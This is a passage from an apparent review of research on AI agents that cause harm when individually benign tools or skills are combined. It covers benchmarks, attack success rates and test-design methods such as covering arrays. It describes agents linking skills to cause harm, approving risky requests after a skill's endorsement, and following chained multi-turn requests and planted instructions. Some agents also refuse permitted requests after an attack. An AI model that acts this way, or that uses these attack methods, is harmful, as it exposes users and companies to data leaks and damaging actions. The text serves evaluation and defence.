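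This estimate assumes that the reviewers are independent. If both are language models that overlook the same kinds of danger, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on recognizing when two descriptions mean the same thing. Tetteh and colleagues found that matching descriptions by shared words gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. Missing that many matches would make the estimate much too high.

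### Approving sets instead of forbidding them

A company can also keep a list of approved permission sets, and deploy an agent only if all its permissions fall within one of them. Any other agent goes to a reviewer. A combination that nobody has considered then causes a delay, whereas a list of forbidden combinations would let it through.

Approving a set of permissions also covers every smaller set within it, as long as no permission in it makes another safer. But approving two sets separately doesn't cover the two combined. If the company has approved one agent that reads the vendor file and another that fetches web pages, an agent that does both still needs a review. The company would have to repeat reviews as tools and data changed, and a reviewer could still approve a set without noticing the danger in it.

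## What happens when tools that pass alone are used together?

A permission screen can show that a set of tools makes some harm possible. To measure how often an agent would cause that harm, researchers have to run the agent with those tools. They compare an isolated test, in which the agent has one tool or skill, with a composed test, in which it has several. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the specified harmful outcome occurred.

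Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, made the most direct comparison. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests three ways in which one skill's output can make a later step harmful:

- **Capability flow.** One skill finds something, and another skill acts on it.
- **Trust transfer.** A skill's favorable review makes a harmful action look safe.
- **Authorization confusion.** The agent treats a skill's advice as permission.

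The agents worked with simulated files, services and approval systems. A trial counted as a success only if the harmful event, such as a change to a device's settings, happened in the simulation. Describing the harmful action or calling a skill without effect did not count.

### Finding a target and acting on it

The capability-flow test has 150 cases, each pairing a first skill that can only look things up with a second that can change or send something. For example, one skill might list files and the other might put them in a report. Xie and colleagues ran each case five times under each of five conditions on nine models, or 750 trials per condition for each model.

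| Condition | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Control | 0% |
| Lookup skill only | 0% |
| Action skill only | 1.4% |
| Both skills, neutral wording | 33.6% |
| Both skills, explicit instruction to combine them | 35.9% |

The neutral wording described an ordinary task without telling the agents to link the skills, but they still linked them and caused the harm in a third of the trials. A reviewer who ran only the isolated tests would have passed almost everything.

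The scoring rule produces part of this contrast. A trial succeeds only if the first skill finds a target and the second skill makes a change that affects that target. An agent with only the lookup skill can't change anything, so it always scores zero. An agent with only the action skill should score zero too, and in the few trials that succeeded it presumably identified the target some other way. The low isolated scores therefore confirm that neither skill can complete the chain alone. They don't show that each skill is safe, because the rule would not count a trial in which an agent used the action skill alone to switch off the wrong device.

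The rule has a good purpose, to exclude trials where the agent used both skills for unrelated reasons. The composed score also doesn't depend on the comparison. The definition doesn't force agents to complete the chain in a third of trials, and some models almost never completed it.

The explicit instruction tests whether the harmful chains work at all. Most do, since DeepSeek-V4 completed 92.5% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 0.7%, GPT-5.4 completed 4.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.1%. These three models were probably refusing, but a model that couldn't use the skills properly would get the same score. A harmless task that needed the same two skills would help to distinguish refusal from inability. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs every attack with at least one permitted task so that a model can't look trustworthy by refusing everything.

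### A favorable review

In the trust-transfer test, Xie and colleagues asked agents to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. The agents decided either without a review, as the control, or after a security skill had endorsed the installation. Across five models, with 401 trials per model, harmful installations rose from 1.1% without the endorsement to 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 never installed the harmful skill without an endorsement and always did with one.

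This is the largest effect in SCR-Bench, but it's debatable whether the security skill passed alone, because it wrongly endorsed something harmful. A test that had it review a few harmful skills and checked its answers might have found the fault without running it alongside another skill. The agents trusted the skill's verdict, as many employees would trust a report from their security department. The result is still worrying, because it means one bad reviewer can almost completely undo a model's own caution.

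The test also doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the endorsement's content. To find out, the researchers would need to give agents an irrelevant or unfavorable report before the same decision. *One Skill Too Many* (2026), which examined conflicts between coding skills, included this kind of control. For all 312 of its pairs, it compared adding a similar skill with adding an unrelated one, to separate the effect of the particular skill from the effect of having any additional skill.

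### Advice mistaken for permission

In the authorization-confusion test, an agent decides whether to approve a risky request in an area such as finance, privacy or human resources. Xie and colleagues varied what the agent saw before it decided. They tested ten models on 118 cases. Only 52 cases met their stricter standard for the condition with plain findings, so they reported those cases separately.

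| What the agent saw first | Risky approvals, 118 cases | Risky approvals, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A description of the related task | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from an advisory skill | – | 18.4% |
| A stronger assessment from an advisory skill | 34.0% | 39.6% |

The agents approved more than twice as many risky requests in the last row as in the first. They had no more authority to do so, because even the stronger assessment did not include formal approval.

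The task description alone, before any skill had given advice, accounted for 11.3 of the 18.3 points between the first and last rows, so combining skills explains less than half of this increase. In the 52 cases, plain findings from a skill raised approvals by 3.8 points, while the task description raised them by 20.5. Relevant background and confident wording seem to matter more than whether the text came from another skill. An agent that approves invoices always has relevant background, so its normal rate of risky approvals is probably closer to the rate in the second row than to the rate in the first.

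### The same skills with different models

The averages hide enormous differences between models. A dash in the table means that SCR-Bench has no result for that model.

| Model | Capability flow, neutral wording | Trust transfer, with endorsement | Authorization confusion, unrelated text → stronger assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 8.7% → 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0% → 17.6% |
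| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5% → 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | – | 2.9% → 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0% → 35.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | – | 10.5% → 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | – | 20.1% → 52.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 19.4% → 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | – | 26.9% → 43.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | – | – | 47.3% → 88.4% |

Given the same skills and tasks, nine models had capability-flow rates ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. The risk therefore depends on both the model and its permission set, and neither alone is enough to predict it. A permission screen would give all nine models the same result.

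A model's score on one mechanism is also a poor predictor of its score on another. Claude Opus 4.5 has the best possible score in capability flow and the worst possible score in trust transfer, so a company that chose it based on the first test alone would miss its weakness in the second.

A newer version of a model does not always do better. GPT-5.5 completed the capability-flow chain about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to persuade with an endorsement than Claude Opus 4.5. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore repeat its composed tests, even if the agent's permissions stay the same.

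### Does the combination cause the harm?

A model that does something harmful when it has two skills might have done the same with one skill or none. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *When Safe Skills Collide*. They gave six models the same harmful request, to download a program and run it, and changed only the skills that the models could see. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 12 of 18 with two unrelated skills, and 11 of 18 with a pair whose combined abilities matched the request, so the dangerous pair did not make them more willing.

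This is a reason not to blame a combination for everything that happens in its presence. But the request was explicit, and the test recorded the models' answers without giving them tools, so a model didn't need the skills to agree. The test shows that skills don't necessarily weaken a model's judgment about an openly harmful request. In SCR-Bench's neutral condition, the harm depended on what the agent did with the skills during an ordinary task.

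Wang and colleagues also measured how often a simple screen raises false alarms about pairs. They tested all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 public skills that had each passed their rules individually, and the rules flagged 22.25% of the pairs. One reviewer checked a sample of the matches between a pair and a rule and found that only about one in five was a real risk. That reviewer had already seen two language models' verdicts, and a second reviewer might have reached a different figure.

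In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found clearer evidence that the choice of pair matters. From 4,000 public skills, they selected 560 pairs whose combined abilities covered a harmful task, such as stealing credentials. Each of three security scanners passed about 98% of the selected skills. With only an ordinary task description, the selected pairs caused the harm in 17.0% of trials, compared with 3.1% for random pairs. If merely having two skills were the problem, the random pairs should have caused harm about as often.

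The harm rate here also depended on the prompt and the model. When the prompt included hints that helped connect the two skills, the selected pairs caused harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o mini.

Skills can also change an agent's behavior without giving it new permissions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave five fairly small models harmful requests with and without written guidance on how to do ordinary tasks well, keeping the tools and permissions the same. In one simulated household, an agent without the guidance refused to microwave a cellphone, but with the guidance it put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

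Across three benchmarks, the guidance raised the agents' accuracy on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. It also raised the share of harmful requests on which they took an unsafe action by 10.3 points. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of trials with guidance relevant to the request, 43.4% with randomly chosen guidance, and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. A permission screen would not detect the increase in unsafe actions, because the agents' permissions never changed.

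Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that SCR-Bench may undercount harm. An agent handled 50 requests safely without the guidance and unsafely with it. In 24 of the 50, the agent took an unsafe action but did not complete the harmful goal. A test that counts only completed chains would record those 24 as safe.

### From one path to many

Xie and colleagues describe the risk of a single path, meaning a particular sequence of skills, with a short formula:

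r = a × q.

Here *a* is the chance that the agent takes the path in a given situation, and *q* is the chance that the path ends in harm if the agent takes it. Suppose the accounts-payable agent reads the vendor file and then fetches a web page in 2% of its tasks, and that 5% of those tasks leak a supplier's bank details. The path's risk is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one task in a thousand. The company could reduce *a* to zero by removing the web tool, or reduce *q* by limiting which sites the agent can visit.

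SCR-Bench doesn't measure *a* and *q* separately, but its two wordings give a rough idea of them. An explicit instruction to combine the skills should push *a* close to 1. With that instruction, the average success rate rose only from 33.6% to 35.9%, so the agents seem to have linked the skills almost as readily on their own. If so, the models differ mostly in *q*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a partial exception, since its success rate rose from 30.0% to 41.9%.

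For an agent with many possible paths, Xie and colleagues give an approximation:

R = 1 − (1 − r̄)^N.

R is the chance that at least one path ends in harm, r̄ is the average risk per path, and N is the number of paths. An agent with 50 tools has N = 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. If each pair has a risk of r̄ = 0.001, then R = 1 − 0.999^2,450, or about 91%.

That figure assumes that the paths fail independently, which is doubtful. Xie and colleagues call the formula a "risk-accounting approximation rather than an independence claim". All the paths run through the same model and share many tools. A planted instruction that hijacks the agent could make hundreds of paths dangerous at once, while nearly all might be safe on a day without one. If all 2,450 paths failed together or not at all, the chance of harm would be only 0.1%.

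An average risk of 0.001 per pair is also much higher than it sounds, because it implies 2,450 × 0.001 = 2.45 harmful paths per task. An agent that uses four different tools in a task covers only six ordered pairs, even if each tool can influence every later one. To reach 2.45 harmful paths, about 41% of those pairs would have to end in harm. Most of the 2,450 pairs can't do anything in a given task, so a realistic average would be far lower.

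The same arithmetic is more convincing when N is the number of tasks, because separate tasks are closer to independent than paths within a task. They aren't fully independent, since one attacker may send many invoices. If one task in a thousand ends in harm, an agent has about a 91% chance of causing harm at least once in 2,450 tasks, or 25 working days at 100 invoices a day. Small risks can also accumulate within a single task. *G-CARB* (2026) reports that a whole task can cause substantial harm even when the rate of harmful steps is low.

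### Requests spread over a conversation

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the user is the attacker and makes a series of requests that each look reasonable until the last one completes the harm. In its example, a user has an agent compress an important document into an archive, delete the original as a duplicate, and later clear out old archives, destroying the only copy.

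The researchers built 483 cases with chains of two to six tool calls, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. On average, the eight agents carried out the final harmful action within three turns of conversation in 91.2% of cases. The rate ranged from 77.8% for Magistral-Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, and the agents explicitly refused less than 4% of the time.

These figures don't mean that nine in ten such attacks would succeed against a working system. Li and colleagues kept only the chains they had confirmed would work in the environment. They also wrote a conversation in which the earlier steps had already happened, and tested only whether the agent would take the last one. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results, and each result comes from a single run.

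The comparison with a single request is more informative. On 390 of the cases, STAC's full method succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for one message asking for the same final result. The earlier steps added about 22 percentage points, but the agents usually did the harmful thing without them. In SCR-Bench's capability-flow test, by contrast, almost all the harm required both skills. STAC is better evidence that agents fail to consider the whole conversation than that each request is safe alone.

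An unrelated earlier conversation can weaken an agent's resistance to an attack. In tests by Hashemi Rad and colleagues, simulated customers completed a separate, harmless task before trying to get an agent to break a shop's rules. Across six models, this raised the average failure rate by about 17%. Failures included refusing a permitted request after the attack, so some of the increase may come from agents that had become too suspicious.

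Defensive prompts helped only a little in Li and colleagues' tests. Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits before every tool call cut the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%. But the attacker could try again, and by the third turn the rate was 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without a defense. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments kept the third-turn rate lower, at 78.1%. On three other models, the third-turn rate with defensive prompts was between 74.3% and 92.5%.

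The attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less. In the main tests, the attacker could see the environment's data and starting state. In a further test of GPT-4.1 on real file and browser tools, the attacker knew only what each tool was for and had to discover the rest. The success rate was 35.5%, or 12.5% without a chain prepared in advance. The attacker's ignorance may not explain the whole drop, because the tasks and tools also differed and the comparison covered only 32 tasks. The higher success rate in the main tests is still relevant, because an employee, or someone who has taken over an employee's account, might know a good deal about the company's systems.

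### Chains compared with direct persuasion

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) is a broader benchmark, with 644 cases in 28 environments. It covers five kinds of attack, one of which adapts Li and colleagues' method of chaining tools. The table compares chaining with an attack that tries to persuade the agent to do the whole harmful task. The last two columns show the results for chaining when the researchers added either a safety reminder to the agent's instructions or a filter for harmful requests.

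| Model | Persuasion | Chaining | Chaining, with reminder | Chaining, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |

Chaining beat persuasion on every model, and by the widest margins on the models that best resisted persuasion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Claude's safeguards resist an openly harmful task but miss one the attacker has divided into harmless-looking steps. This is plausible, but the chaining attack could run for 20 turns and the persuasion attack for only seven. Jiang and colleagues found that more turns made the persuasion attack more successful, so a fair comparison would give both attacks the same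 limit.

The filter's results suggest that the steps didn't all look harmless. It stopped many more chaining attacks than persuasion attacks. With Claude, for example, it cut the success rate of chaining by 26.6 points and of persuasion by only 2.5. Either the filter recognized something suspicious in the chained requests, or it blocked many ordinary-looking requests, which would make it annoying to use. Even with the filter, chaining attacks succeeded nearly half the time or more on every model.

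### Results on newer models

Success rates above 90% may no longer be typical. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Li and colleagues' method and its own method on four newer models in October 2026. The simulated environment had 30 services, such as email and document storage, with 914 tools in total. Each method produced 250 scenarios per model.

| Model | STAC | X-AgentRed |
|---|---|---|
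| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 12.4% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0% | 19.6% |
| Average | 10.5% | 19.2% |

The drop from 91.2% to 10.5% doesn't measure how much the danger fell, because the two tests differed. Jung and colleagues required the user's request to be harmless and to have a safe way to complete it, but the original STAC attacks ended with the user asking for the harmful step. Jung and colleagues also counted every scenario, including those in which the harmful chain may never have worked, whereas Li and colleagues discarded chains that failed. The newer models may well be safer, but this comparison can't show by how much.

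The lower figures may still be more relevant to a company whose users are honest. An agent that causes harm in 6% to 32% of scenarios while carrying out a harmless request is a serious problem, even if the scenarios were designed to provoke harm. But they are not a sample of ordinary work, so these rates can't be used to predict how often a deployed agent would fail.

The worst model also depends on the method. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest rate under STAC, while GLM-5.2 has by far the highest under X-AgentRed. One reason may be that X-AgentRed searches more widely. It follows a map of which tools' results make other tools usable, and its tests used 41.5% of the available tools on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC. A low rate can therefore mean either that the agent is careful or that the tests didn't include the combinations that would have made it fail.

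Of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate under both methods, but it also designed the X-AgentRed scenarios and simulated the tools' responses. It might have been less likely to write scenarios that exploit its own blind spots. Repeating the tests with a different model in both roles would show whether it still has the lowest rate.

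## How should capability evaluations test combinations?

Evaluators have to plan which tools to make available together and how many trials to run. Otherwise, they can't tell a careful agent from one that nobody has tested thoroughly. Reviews that examine each tool separately omit this planning.

### Who tests one tool at a time?

People who vet skills mostly check them one at a time. Xie and colleagues describe scanners that read a skill's code and instructions for signs of malice or bad design. They cite a large study that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of public skills. But a scanner that reads one skill doesn't check what another skill might do with the first skill's output.

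MCP also describes tools one at a time. A developer can label a tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. Software should assume the worst about an unlabeled tool. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, these hints can't reveal the risk of a combination, because the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what other tools the agent has. In March 2026 the project had five proposals for new labels or related features, and it suggested asking whether each would help software assess combinations. Even good labels would have limits, since a dishonest server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

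OpenAI's guide for companies recommends classifying each action by its impact. It also recommends reviewing capabilities in combination and treating tests of combinations as "first-class security tests".

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often divide a task by stage rather than by tool. In a method Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluators prepare the starting point of each stage and run the agent from there several times. The agent may have every tool it needs, but the method doesn't test whether it can complete all the stages in a row. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities can support effective action when combined in a workflow, so an assessment should cover both the abilities and how they interact.

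Other evaluations do give the agent a full set of tools. Jung and colleagues' tests, described above, offered 914. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models access to nine simulated apps with 457 operations between them. They kept the tools the same and added four hazards to each task, first separately and then together:

- someone other than the user asks for a change that only the user should make
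- a record contains a planted instruction
- a message asks the agent to change something in an app that the task doesn't involve
- an operation returns an error that doesn't show whether it worked

On average, the models completed 69.5% of tasks without hazards and 31.3% with all four hazards. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Planted instructions, which get the most attention in agent security, reduced completion the least. They caused the models to fail 9.7% of the tasks they had previously completed, compared with 42.2% for requests from the wrong person. An evaluation that covered only prompt injection would have missed most of the decline, even with every tool enabled.

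### What can a single-tool test show?

If an agent misuses a tool when it has no others, the evaluator knows where the fault is and can often fix it easily. The evaluator learns much less if the agent doesn't misuse the tool. An agent that never causes harm with tool A or tool B alone might cause it in anywhere from 0% to 100% of trials with both, as the differences between models in SCR-Bench showed.

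A model that does badly on one hazard won't necessarily do as badly on a combination either. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.6% of Lia and Roy Dipta's tasks when the only hazard was a request from the wrong person, and 56.0% with the other three hazards added. GPT-6 Astra also improved, from 66.7% to 72.5%. Perhaps seeing several odd messages at once made these models more cautious. But 12 of the 16 models did worse with the extra hazards.

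An agent can also pass a test because it never encountered the danger. In the runs with all four hazards, the planted instruction reached the agent only 56.0% of the time. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs, but in 19.5% of the runs where they had read it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which seemed bad at reusing what it had found earlier in a task because it usually failed to reach the point where there was anything to reuse. Evaluators should therefore record whether the agent read the planted text or reached the relevant step, as well as what it did next.

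### Why multiplying stage results can mislead

An evaluator can estimate how often an agent gets every stage right by multiplying the success rates for each stage, but this assumes that the stages are independent. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within the limits of their skills, multiplies the rates for choosing the right skill and for then using only the tools that skill calls for. The result is below 15% for all ten models. *FORTIS* notes the independence assumption and calls the estimate an optimistic upper bound.

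Multiplying the success rates of the two stages may not give an upper bound on how often a model succeeds in both. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of requests in one stage and 35% in the other. The product is 14%, but if the same easy requests succeed in both stages, the true figure could be as high as 35%. *FORTIS* measures good behavior, so an estimate that is too low makes the model look worse than it is, whereas in an evaluation of a dangerous task it would make the model look safer.

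Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* when stage results can support a claim about the whole task. One condition is that nothing that happened earlier makes success at a stage more likely than the tests indicated. A shared cause breaks this condition. If 10% of attacks get past each of two stages, multiplying the rates gives 1% getting past both. But if the same attacks succeed at each stage, perhaps because the model has a weakness for a certain kind of wording, 10% get past both.

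The estimated chance of completing a whole task can depend heavily on whether success at one stage is independent of success at the others. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reexamined a four-stage task on which two Gemini models had failed all ten runs at every stage. A model with an 8.8% chance of success at each stage would still have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 runs, so the results don't firmly rule out a rate that high. If the stages are independent, such a model would complete all four in a single attempt 0.006% of the time. If success at one stage guarantees success at the others, it would do so 8.8% of the time, or nearly 1,500 times as often.

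An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on whether it has to start again after a failure. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has an independent 5% chance of success at each. Its chance of completing all four in a row is 1 in 160,000. Now suppose it gets 100 attempts, each at a single stage. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of finishing is at most 0.06%. If it keeps each completed stage, the chance is about 74%. A coding agent that saves its work to disk is closer to the second case.

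For the Gemini results, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit was 185 attempts if the agent lost all progress after a failure, but only 10 if it kept its progress. Both calculations used the same stage results, so an evaluator can't estimate risk from those results without knowing how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

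Evaluators make a different error when they overlook a second route and so underestimate the agent. OpenCode's Plan mode, described earlier, restricts file editing but leaves the agent with a shell that can edit files. An evaluator who tested only the editing tool would record a failure at that stage and might conclude that the agent couldn't finish the task. If the tested route works 1% of the time and an independent second route works 5% of the time, an agent that tries both succeeds about 6% of the time.

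Finally, the prepared starting points may differ from the states an agent reaches by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier finding that estimates built from stages can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Evaluators therefore need some complete runs, even if few succeed.

### Measuring an interaction

To find out how much harm comes from combining two tools, an evaluator needs four conditions: neither tool, tool A alone, tool B alone, and both. If *h* is the harm rate in each condition, the interaction is

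I = h(both) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither).

The last term corrects for harm that would happen anyway. Suppose an agent causes harm in 2% of trials whatever tools it has. Subtracting both single-tool rates removes that 2% twice, so the evaluator has to add it back once. The interaction then correctly comes to 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0.

For the capability-flow test in SCR-Bench, the interaction is 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0 = 32.2 percentage points. It ranges from 90.0 points for DeepSeek-V4 to −1.2 for Claude Opus 4.5. A negative figure means the agent caused less harm with both tools than expected from the single-tool results, although a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance.

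An agent can be dangerous even if the interaction between its tools is small. If an agent with a shell causes harm in 30% of trials, and adding email leaves the rate at 30%, the interaction may be zero but the agent is still dangerous. A company should use the total harm rate to decide whether to deploy an agent. The interaction helps it choose a remedy, because separating two tools will do little good if one of them causes the harm by itself.

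Testing every combination of three tools takes eight conditions, including one with no tools. Suppose a web reader, a file reader and a message sender each supply one part of the lethal trifecta and do nothing else. The full set could then have a data theft rate of 30% even if every single tool and every pair had a rate of zero, so testing only the pairs would miss the risk.

Adding up different kinds of harm can also hide an interaction. Lia and Roy Dipta's four hazards lowered the completion rate by a total of 67.3 points when tested separately, but by only 38.2 points when combined. The combined drop was smaller partly because the hazards often spoiled the same tasks, and each task can fail only once. But 18.9% of the failures in the combined runs had not occurred in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Lia and Roy Dipta describe this share as an upper bound, and some of these failures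 may have been absent from the single-hazard runs by luck. An evaluator should still calculate the interaction separately for leaks, wrong payments and other outcomes, so that a fall in one doesn't cancel out a rise in another.

### Testing ten tools in six configurations

Ten tools that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Software testers have long faced this problem with programs that have many settings. One solution is a covering array, a list of configurations that includes every combination of values for every small group of settings. An array of strength 2 does this for every pair, so for any two tools it includes configurations with both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

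Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, report that ten on-off factors need only six configurations to cover all pairs. Here is one such array:

| Configuration | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Every tool is off in configuration 1 and on in exactly three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so each of the ten tools can have a different set of three. Any two tools are on together in at least one configuration, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Because their sets differ, each is also on in at least one configuration where the other is off. Both are off in configuration 1, so the six configurations cover all four on/off settings of all 45 pairs.

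They don't cover every group of three. Tools 1, 6 and 10 are never on together, so if they were the web reader, the file reader and the message sender, these tests would miss the theft. Covering larger groups takes more configurations:

| Largest group covered | Configurations needed for ten tools |
|---|---|
| 2 tools | 6 |
| 3 tools | 12 |
| 4 tools | 24 |
| 5 tools | 48 to 56 |
| 6 tools | 96 to 116 |

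The last two rows are ranges because, when Lawrence and colleagues wrote, nobody knew the exact minimum.

A company that plans to deploy one agent should start by testing that agent's exact permission set. Turning on every permission makes every combination available, but the agent may always choose the same few tools. For example, an agent with a limited payment tool might never pay through its web browser until the payment tool fails. Testing smaller sets of permissions can expose such a route. Covering arrays are even more useful to a company that lets its staff assemble agents from a shared catalog, since any of the 1,024 configurations might be deployed.

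An evaluator could also vary factors other than tools, such as whether the agent has a memory, whether a person approves its messages, and whether its inbox contains a planted instruction.

### How large a group is enough?

NIST, the US standards institute, has collected evidence on how many factors combine to cause failures in ordinary software. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST's *Our Research Program* says that nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six factors. If every failure involves *t* factors or fewer, testing all groups of *t* will cover every combination that can cause a failure. NIST cautions that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

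The pattern may not carry over to agents. NIST's evidence comes from conventional software, such as programs in medical devices, where the same inputs usually cause the same failure. An agent might misuse a pair of tools only once in 50 trials. An attacker can also search for rare combinations, whereas most software bugs are accidents. ChainFuzzer's sampled chains averaged 3.7 links, so an evaluator who tested only pairs would probably miss many of them. Testing groups of four, which takes 24 configurations for ten tools, seems more sensible where the agent could do serious harm.

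Some combinations also make no sense, such as a tool that edits search results without a tool that searches. Excluding them while keeping the list of tests short is a hard computing problem, and the last few pairs take many tests to cover. In *SeqTG* (2026), two widely used programs used about 40% of their tests to cover the final 10% of pairs.

### Order and blame

An agent given a set of tools from a covering array still chooses which ones to use and in what order. The order can determine whether private data leaks. Three tools can be used in six orders, or more if the agent uses a tool twice. Evaluators should therefore log the order of the agent's actions and count a combination as tested only if the agent used it in a relevant order. They can prompt the agent toward an order it rarely chooses, but the harm rate then measures what the agent does when prompted, not how often it would choose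 that order by itself.

When a configuration causes harm, the evaluator still has to find out which tools caused it. NIST treats this as a separate research problem. Simple reasoning can narrow the possibilities. Suppose only configuration 2 in the array above causes harm. It contains 15 pairs of tools, but 12 of them are also on together in a configuration that causes no harm. That leaves three possible causes: tools 1 and 6, tools 2 and 5, and tools 3 and 4. The evaluator can test each pair by itself.

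This reasoning is reliable only if a dangerous pair causes harm nearly every time. With an agent, one of the other 12 pairs may be dangerous but have caused no harm in its second configuration by chance. The cause could also be a group of three or more tools, in which case none of the three suspected pairs would cause harm alone.

Once the evaluator has narrowed down the tools, *AgentCheck* (2026) can help narrow down the cause. It replays a task with the same tools and stored responses, changing only one response, for example by adding a planted instruction to an invoice. If the agent then behaves differently, the change is the likely reason. Repeating both versions several times helps avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect.

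### How many trials?

If an agent causes no harm in 300 independent trials, its true harm rate could still be about 1%. An agent with a 1% harm rate would have a roughly 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 trials without causing harm. If that agent processed 100 invoices a day, it would mishandle about one a day. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without harm.

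The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. Running 60 cases five times each produces 300 results but covers only 60 situations. For this reason, Lia and Roy Dipta kept all the versions of each task together when they estimated how much their averages might vary with a different set of tasks.

Each configuration needs its own trials. At 300 trials per configuration, covering every pair of ten tools takes 1,800 trials, covering every group of four takes 7,200, and testing all 1,024 configurations takes 307,200. If an evaluator sees no harm in the 1,800 trials, a claimed rate below 0.2% applies only to the average over the six configurations. In the array above, 15 of the 45 pairs are enabled together in only one configuration, so only 300 trials test each of those pairs.

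Even many trials without a failure are evidence only about the kinds of task and attack the evaluator included, and an attacker may try others.

### Using rules to choose tests

An evaluator can use a permission screen to decide what to test first. For the accounts-payable agent, the evaluator could start by using realistic invoices and planted instructions to test the four pairs of tools that the screen flagged. Testers often prioritize combinations when they can't run them all, as *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) notes. Software such as SeqTG can also build a covering array that includes any combinations the tester requires.

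The evaluator should reserve some tests for combinations that the screen passed. An evaluator who tests only the combinations that the rules flag can discover that a rule is too strict, but can't find a danger that the rules miss.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for such omissions in three agent safety benchmarks. They had a language model list sequences of tools that an agent might use for an ordinary request and describe how each could go wrong. For instance, a search might return two people with the same name, and the agent might pay one of them without asking which the user meant. The model then turned these scenarios into test cases, varying the users and how much they left to the agent's judgment.

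To see whether a benchmark already covered the new cases, Chen and colleagues turned the benchmark's known failures into short rules about what the agent must or must not do. They added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time, removing the new cases that the agent handled safely after each addition. At the end, the agent still handled more than 20% of the new cases unsafely, which suggests that the benchmarks had left out many kinds of failure.

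The exact figure is hard to interpret. An agent may have ignored a rule that covered a case, making the benchmark look less complete than it is. This seems likely because the main tests used older, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. But each case got another chance to pass whenever Chen and colleagues added a rule, so some may have passed by luck.

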